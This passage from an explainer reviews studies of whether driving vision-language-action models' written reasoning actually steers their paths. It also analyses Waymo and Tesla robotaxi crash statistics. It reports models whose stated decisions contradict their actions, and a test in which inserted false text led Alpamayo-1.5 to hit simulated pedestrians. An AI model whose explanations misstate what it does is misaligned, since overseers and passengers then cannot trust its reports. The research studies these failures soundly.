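Here aₜ and bₜ are the positions on the two paths at waypoint t, and T is the number of waypoints. A path may shift slightly after any change of wording, even a harmless one. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

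paired effect = ADE(path after edit, original path) − ADE(path after paraphrase, original path)

If a swap moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the paired effect is 0.6 metres. For comparison, the tests also measured how far the path moved when the camera images were blanked. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, with three runs each. The table gives the average effects in metres.

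| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Blanked cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
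| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The presence of text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. Deleting the text or using filler moved their paths by an average of 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three changes of meaning averaged 3.26%. Telling ORION to do the wrong thing had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. The three changes of meaning moved its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the camera input did, but deleting the sentence moved it no more than a paraphrase did. So a false sentence can change the path, but the model's own sentence seems to add little to what the images already determine. Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version without the reinforcement learning used in Alpamayo-1.5, responded strongly only to the mistake edit.

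Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. It looks weak partly because they compare it with blanking the cameras, which removes nearly all the information the model has. In absolute terms, the mistake edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. The ADE measures only how far a path moves, so these figures do not show whether the car would have done what the new text stated.

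### Removing the named object

To test whether the named object mattered, the researchers erased it from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the models again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. They checked the edited images by hand and discarded any that still showed a trace of the object, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights.

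The new texts no longer cited the erased objects, so the texts depend on the images. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original text gave a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, the new text gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason for nudging left, yet the path stayed about the same. So the truck probably had not shaped the path. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

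Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited texts with the paths that came with them. When AutoVLA's text stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is no better than chance. ORION's texts stated a direction too rarely to judge whether its paths matched.

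The problem may be smaller than the Alpamayo figures suggest. On a road that bends to the right, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it was heading. Many of Alpamayo's stated moves are small nudges like this, which a curve can easily hide. AutoVLA's result has a different weakness as evidence of faithfulness. Its words and path usually agreed on direction, but changing the words barely changed the path, so both probably follow from the images and the navigation instruction.

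### Text that matches the path and text that steers it

An independent test, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), supports this distinction. Researchers at Uber's self-driving research group ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA and first checked how often the text and the action agreed, for example whether the car slowed when the text called for slowing. ORION's text and actions agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% in one situation, mainly because the car braked early and the text still called for braking when the car had almost stopped.

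ORION's explanations look more faithful when judged by agreement alone. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written while braking and used it to replace the model's text at every step of a drive on an empty road. This shortened the predicted three-second path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's path therefore responds to something in the text other than its meaning.

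Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When the researchers inserted text about a car that was not there, the model drove 20.1 metres less than normal over 5.9 seconds. In simulations that contained an obstacle, they also inserted text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane, which is much easier to see.

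These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage, so the simulator's images are unfamiliar to it, and Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds. On real footage, Manalu and colleagues found smaller effects, but all three changes of meaning still moved Alpamayo-1.5's path. Alpamayo's text therefore had some influence in both studies, and the Uber results suggest that this influence grows when the images are less clear.

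A faithful explanation can also be unsafe, because if the text really steers the car, an error in the text can cause a crash. Text that doesn't affect the driving avoids this risk but is no use for explaining what the car did. Nguyen and colleagues found that neither design avoids both problems.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

Developers have a reason to make models write text even if the text explains nothing, because writing it may improve the driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance, and point out that functional reasoning need not be faithful. For example, writing a few sentences gives a model more computation before it settles on a path, which might help regardless of their content.

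The Stanford-led team looked for a link between Alpamayo's explanations and its driving in 200 driving scenes. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. An annotator saw the camera image and both versions' explanations, and judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The team then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

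Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the text had stayed the same or become worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text had also improved, so there may be a connection, but the team calls it weak and inconclusive. The 200 scenes are split into six categories, with only about 33 scenes in each on average. Nobody edited the texts in this comparison either, so it cannot show whether a text influenced a path.

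Foutter and colleagues then tried to train better reasoning. Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision, such as "yield" or "lane keeping", before it outputs a path. A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, checks five links: whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. If R is 1 for a link that holds and 0 for one that does not, the score for the whole text is the product:

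consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

A single broken link makes the score zero. In training, the team rewarded both the critic's estimated probability for each link and staying close to the human driver's path. They trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany.

| Training | Path error (ADE, metres) | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
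| Reward for path accuracy only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward from the Pinocchio critic | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training for path accuracy alone, but increased the path error by about 4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training examples and graded the final results, so part of the gain may be a better fit to Gemini's judgments. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the links in a sample of 100 texts.

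The team also painted hazards, such as fires, wrong-way cars and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes, and all the models missed most of these hazards. The team's planner responded properly in both its text and its path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to only about five scenes and three scenes, respectively.

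Even perfect consistency would not prove that reasoning is faithful. Foutter and colleagues show that if a path comes from the text, every link must hold, provided the checker makes no mistakes. But a model could also pass all five checks by working out its path straight from the images and writing a matching account separately. ORION came close to this in the Uber tests, where its actions agreed closely with its text but did not respond to the text's meaning. A counterfactual test is needed to tell the two cases apart.

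### Binding the path to the stated decision

Another approach is to build a model whose path has to follow its decision. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, started from an earlier model, MindDrive. In simulated driving, MindDrive's stated speed decision contradicted its planned path in 83.5% of frames. In one simulated scene, its stated decision was to keep a slow or moderate speed, but its planned path had the car speeding up, and the car hit a pedestrian. In the contradictions where the researchers could compare both text and path with an expert driver, the text was the wrong one in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. A passenger who relied on MindDrive's text would therefore often have misjudged what the car was about to do.

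A decision in Commit2Drive is one of four options (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target value, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule derives the decision from any three-second path. The path counts as a stop if its final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, as slowing or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as keeping speed otherwise. The researchers could therefore count contradictions between the stated decision and the path without a human or a language model as judge.

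The main change was in the training data. Recorded driving has only one decision and one path for each scene, so a planner can learn to produce the path from the images alone, without using the decision. Zhang and colleagues added a path for every other decision that would have been safe and legal in the scene. The same images then go with several paths, so the planner has to use the decision to produce the right one.

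On ten simulated routes, the planned path contradicted the stated decision in 1.8% of frames. When the researchers forced a different decision, the path followed it in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. This counterfactual test is much stronger evidence than the low contradiction rate alone. Without the alternative paths in training, contradictions rose from 2.0% to 25.0%.

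Zhang and colleagues describe this consistency as learned, not guaranteed. Software could check it during a drive, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitors that compare a model's reasoning with its planned path. The method also has clear limits:

- It covers only speed, and not steering.
- What the car went on to do still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the model makes a new plan at every step and may replace the decision a moment later.
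- It binds the path to the decision but not to the reason. A car could reliably slow down whenever its text calls for slowing, and still give the wrong cause.

A model whose stated decisions match its planned paths does not necessarily drive better. Commit2Drive completed 55.9% of the 220 routes in a standard simulator test. SimLingo, a model of similar size trained on different data, completed 67.3%, although its stated decisions contradicted its planned paths in 49.3% of frames.

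### Driving like a human and driving well

A path that looks right can also be wrong. Researchers often score a driving model by the average displacement error (ADE) between its path and the one a human driver took in the same recorded scene. This is an *open-loop* test, because the recording continues the same way whatever the model outputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the model controls a simulated car, so its decisions affect the situations it has to handle next.

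*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of test using 45 models trained to steer in a simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and success at reaching the destination had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Two models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. A single badly timed turn can cause a crash while hardly changing the average error. Adding views from side-facing cameras to the open-loop test raised the correlation to 0.77, apparently because those views resemble what a car sees when it has drifted off course.

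The design that scores better on one kind of test can score worse on the other. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenes, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Similarity to the human path | Driving score, other cars replayed | Driving score, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
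| IDM, a formula for following traffic | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates and scores 15 options | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open predicted the human path better than any other planner, although it used only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. In one scene it chose the same lane as the human driver, but its small errors added up until the car left the road. IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, chose a different lane and stayed safely in it, so it scored low on similarity to the human path but high on driving. These simulations lasted 15 seconds and provided perfect information about the car's surroundings, which favours simple rules. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a similar weakness in another popular test, nuScenes, where models could get top scores from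 the car's own motion alone.

Recent work still finds this gap, but better open-loop tests have narrowed it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from the two kinds of test. For seven methods, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score. The values they list give −0.14, but with so few methods neither figure differs reliably from zero. For eight methods, a newer open-loop score that counts collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. But the method with the best collision score came fifth in closed-loop driving, because it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow.

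Wang and colleagues also cite research at Waymo which found that closed-loop failures fall predictably as imitation error falls among models that share a design. The relationship does not hold across different designs. A developer can therefore use imitation error to track progress on one model, but it is a poor way to choose between models of different designs.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons for the gap. An open-loop test shows a model only situations that a good driver got into, penalises safe alternatives to what that driver did, and leaves out how other road users would react. *LaWanle* (2026) adds that a model trained to copy human driving compounds its errors once it reaches situations the human never did. The limits of open-loop testing also apply to the Pinocchio results, since Foutter and colleagues measured path quality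 only in open-loop tests.

For models that use language, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared answers to three levels of open-loop questions with closed-loop driving. Rank correlations with driving were 0.66 for questions about what is in the scene, 0.60 for questions about how the parts of the scene fit together, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. Models that answered better tended to drive better, but the correlation was weakest for higher-level reasoning, where the answers sound most like explanations.

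## Waymo's crash record and its limits

A crash record is direct evidence of how safely a car drives, whether or not the car also explains its manoeuvres. The largest record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that human drivers would have been in 841 more crashes that injured someone over the same distance in the same areas.

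### From two crash rates to 841 crashes

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the company's estimate for human drivers is 3.77. Multiplying each rate by the distance gives the totals:

- human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 = 1,023 crashes
- Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 = 182 crashes
- difference: 1,023 − 182 = 841 crashes, or 82% fewer

These totals include crashes that another driver caused, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

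The 182 crashes are actual events that Waymo had to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, under a rule called the Standing General Order. The 1,023 figure is an estimate, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the benchmark.

Nearly half of the reduction comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 15 such collisions with injuries, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 and the benchmark predicts 169.

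### The human benchmark

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and government estimates of miles driven. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, described the method when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

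The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. The United States has about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. A robotaxi company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would overstate any fleet's crash rate relative to the national rate by a factor of about 1.7.

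The next step corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to count about 100 crashes for every 68 reported. It makes no such correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off an airbag, because it has no good estimate of how many of those go unreported.

Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 60% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 4.4, the rate human drivers would average with the same mix. Waymo does this calculation with map squares of about half a square mile. In release notes for the data, Waymo (2025) reports that the adjustment raised the injury-crash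 rate for human drivers from 2.97 to 3.84 (29%) in the figures through July 2024.

Both corrections favour Waymo, but its rate would be lower than the human rate even without them. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. If the location adjustment still adds 29%, removing it as well would bring the human rate down to about 2.0, and Waymo's would be 66% lower than that.

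Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human driving are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison could make them look less safe than they are.

Chance also affects the result. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and 182 crashes give a 95% confidence interval of about 156 to 210. That puts Waymo's rate between 0.58 and 0.78 crashes per million miles, which is 79% to 85% below the benchmark. The interval does not allow for errors in the benchmark. Waymo points out that under-reporting may vary between cities, and that its national estimate of under-reporting has no simple confidence interval.

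### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi total, rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total.

The analysis started with 1,692 federal reports from all robotaxi companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Excluding those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads, or happened while a person was driving left 736. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159, and 64 of those cars had no driver.

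Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period, so 64 crashes is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

The result depends on how the researchers sorted the reports. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 incidents, and the researchers counted 64 of those 372 as crashes that a person would have reported, including every "maybe". Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. But the researchers would have had to count 203 to bring Waymo up to the human rate, so some misjudgments would not change the conclusion.

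The table compares the two analyses by city. All rates are per million miles.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's data: Waymo / human | Difference | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS: Waymo / human | Difference | Waymo crashes in the IIHS count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% | 31 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% | 6 |
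| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | +4% | 2 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% | not studied | | |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 / 4.06 | −68% | 64 |

The Austin figure from IIHS means very little because it is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 expected over the same distance at the human rate.

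### Why the San Francisco figures differ

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the company's own data, but its worst in the IIHS study except for Austin. Much of the difference comes from which crashes are counted. The 35% reduction covers all crashes that a person would report. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of about 76%.

The human rate for all crashes is probably too low as well. According to Waymo's release notes, police data in California systematically miss crashes that only damage property. This fits the IIHS data, in which 53% of human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Part of the difference comes from the reporting thresholds, which are $300 of damage in Arizona and $1,000 in California. Leaving out minor crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are and Waymo's advantage look smaller.

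The two analyses also compare Waymo with people driving in different places. Waymo's cars stayed mostly within San Francisco during the IIHS study, but the study's figures for human drivers cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. The human injury rate for San Francisco is 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference, because without it Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Most of the rest presumably comes from the choice of streets. Deciding which drivers and streets make a fair comparison is a version of what philosophers call the reference class problem.

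Finally, 25 crashes are few enough for chance to matter. The 95% interval for San Francisco runs from about 4% to 58% below the human rate.

Waymo's 90% is probably the better estimate for the streets it drives on, but it depends more on modelling than the figures for other cities do. In the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its own rate of 0.67 is still 47% lower than the IIHS human rate of 1.27. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its rate includes minor injuries that someone only alleged, while the human rate includes only injuries in police reports.

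### Caveats from outside experts

Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a robotaxi safe. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is a lower standard than the record of a sober, attentive driver. The researchers also limit their conclusion to the technology Waymo used and the cities it served at the time of the study.

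An analysis found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Empty cars also add traffic. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The benefit to a city is therefore smaller than one would expect from the crash rate per mile. Empty driving is unlikely to cancel that benefit, because at Waymo's rates its cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose.

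Waymo's statistics include pedestrians and cyclists, contrary to a complaint repeated in the notes to a podcast episode, Center for Auto Safety's *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026). They show 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with a predicted 65. The IIHS study could not confirm an improvement for cyclists, but it had only three such crashes. The notes' other complaint, that the statistics rely on outdated versions of the system, is fairer. Waymo combines all its software versions in one average because dividing the miles would make each result less certain, so a recent change for the worse could take a long time to show.

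Insurance claims provide a separate check, since the people making them have a reason to come forward. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo took part in that research.

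### How many miles a rare event needs

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so showing that a car causes fewer of them takes many more miles. The simplest case is a record with no deaths at all. If deaths occur at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−λn)

This falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n miles with no deaths, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

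Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. Measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because 1.96/√96 is 0.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

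The human rate has changed little since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. Waymo's 271.3 million miles therefore nearly match the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their result applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The company considers its mileage too low for a statistically meaningful comparison.

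Waymo's published figure for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone is about 3, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%, which is strong evidence that its cars cause less death and serious injury overall.

At most about three of Waymo's crashes can have been fatal, unless a police report was still missing when Waymo compiled the data. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Six is probably too high for a fair comparison, because Waymo drives more on slow streets. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes.

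If Waymo had no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the rule of three would put its fatal crash rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. If it had three, the 95% interval would run from 0.2 to 3.2, so its rate could be lower or higher than that of human drivers. This mileage is enough to rule out a death rate many times the human one, but the published data do not establish that Waymo's is lower.

A lower death rate is still likely, because deaths and serious injuries often come from the same kinds of crash. Waymo also recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused these crashes, so the test could not reveal kinds of fatal error that only software would make.

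Small numbers cause the same problem in single cities. Waymo's data show a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. At the human rate, Waymo would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over its 8.6 million miles there, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles between June 2025 and mid-January 2026. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compares this with Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 3.5 crashes over the same distance.

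For 14 crashes, the 95% interval is about 7.7 to 23.5. Even the low end is more than twice 3.5, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. Gioino's second comparison uses an NHTSA figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, which makes Tesla's cars look more than eight times worse. That figure is close to the national rate for crashes rather than for crashed vehicles, so it exaggerates the gap.

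The larger problem is that many of the 14 crashes may have been too minor for a human driver to report. Of the five most recent, two were Teslas backing into an object at 1 or 2 mph, one was a collision with a truck at 4 mph, one was a collision with a fixed object at 17 mph, and one was a collision with a bus while the Tesla was standing still. For illustration, if only 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, the share that IIHS found for other companies, about three would remain. The table compares both counts with the IIHS rate for human drivers in Austin, 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles.

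| Crashes counted | Per million miles (95% interval) | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 17.5 (9.6 to 29.4) | 5.0 times the rate |
| 22%, or about 3 | 3.8 (0.8 to 11.0) | 1.1 times the rate |

With three crashes, Tesla's cars could be four times safer than human drivers or three times more dangerous.

The true share for Tesla is probably higher than 22%. The IIHS figure covers 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report almost any contact. In June 2025, just before Tesla's service began, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, though it still requires them when the robotaxi hits something. The share also varied between companies, from 18% for Waymo to 35% for its former competitor Cruise. Researchers would normally check by reading the crash descriptions, but Tesla has them all redacted as confidential business information.

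All of Tesla's cars in this period carried a safety monitor, an employee who could intervene. The 14 crashes are the ones that the software and the monitor together failed to prevent, so the software's crash rate without a monitor would presumably be higher. Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, although remote staff can give them information in confusing situations.

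### What the average missed

A crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymo agreed to a voluntary recall in December 2025, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. The cars kept passing school buses after the update, and Waymo refused to suspend its service around schools.

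Waymo's cars have also failed to recognise closed freeways, which led to a recall in June 2026 (linked in Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). After the recall, on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in the Bay Area, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

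On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban remains until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter reports that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway trips in California because of safety problems.

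The published benchmark covers only surface streets, so the 82% reduction is not evidence that Waymo's freeway driving is safe. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison. The IIHS study has no freeway results either, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways before 2025.

Even on the roads it covers, an average crash rate can hide a serious failure. Suppose a certain situation comes up once every 100,000 miles, the software mishandles it every time, and one failure in 50 injures someone. These failures would add 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.87, which is still 77% below the human rate.

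Cars that share software also tend to make the same mistake. When a human driver misreads a road closure, we learn little about the next driver, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure. The usual confidence intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent. A shared fault could cause many crashes close together, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. However, a successful update repairs the whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

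### The safety case

When Waymo first sent out driverless cars, it had no safety record for driving without a human. It faces a similar problem with every new software version, city and type of road. Before a release, it therefore relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To support this claim, the company divides the risk into separate hazards, sets *acceptance criteria* that a new version must meet before release, and tests the version against them. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving, and the operations around it. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. This is a higher standard than the average human driver used as the benchmark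 in its crash statistics.

In an invented example, a developer claims that its car stops for a school bus with its stop sign out, and sets a criterion of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 approaches. By the rule of three, 3,000 simulated approaches without a failure would support that claim with 95% confidence. The developer would also need evidence that the simulated buses, streets and lighting resemble the real ones, because otherwise the simulated results would be weak evidence of how the car behaves around real buses.

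A safety case can therefore address dangers that don't show up in an average. But it works only if the developer has thought of the hazard, set a strict enough criterion and tested realistically. School buses and construction closures are common on American roads, so at least one of these steps probably failed. The repeated violations after the school bus update suggest that the tests of the fix were inadequate too.

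Waymo uses its crash record as a check on this process. If versions that pass its criteria have few crashes, that is a reason to trust the criteria when it moves to a new city. By the same reasoning, the freeway failures are evidence against the criteria. The argument is also weaker where conditions are new. For example, none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so neither its crash rate nor the human benchmark measures how safe driving in snow is.

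### Why disclosure is part of the evidence

Most of this evidence depends on companies reporting their crashes honestly. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month, and in 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement with the company over the incomplete reports.

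Leaving out the dragging would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the collision was already in the data. But it concealed that the software could start driving again with a person trapped underneath, a fault that mattered for every other Cruise car on the road. Regulators need the details of a crash to find such a fault, and they have to be able to trust the company's account.

Nothing in the data suggests that Waymo hides injury crashes, and it would have to hide a great many to change the overall result. If it had reported only half of them, its true rate would be 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the human benchmark. The insurance claims also make hidden crashes on that scale unlikely. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check on the mileage figures because it compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results agree with Waymo's finding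 that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

Outsiders can't make most of these checks for other companies. Cruise's cars were in 50 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey warns that the federal reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and place, and bar companies from redacting entire crash descriptions.

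## The reasons lenders give for refusing credit

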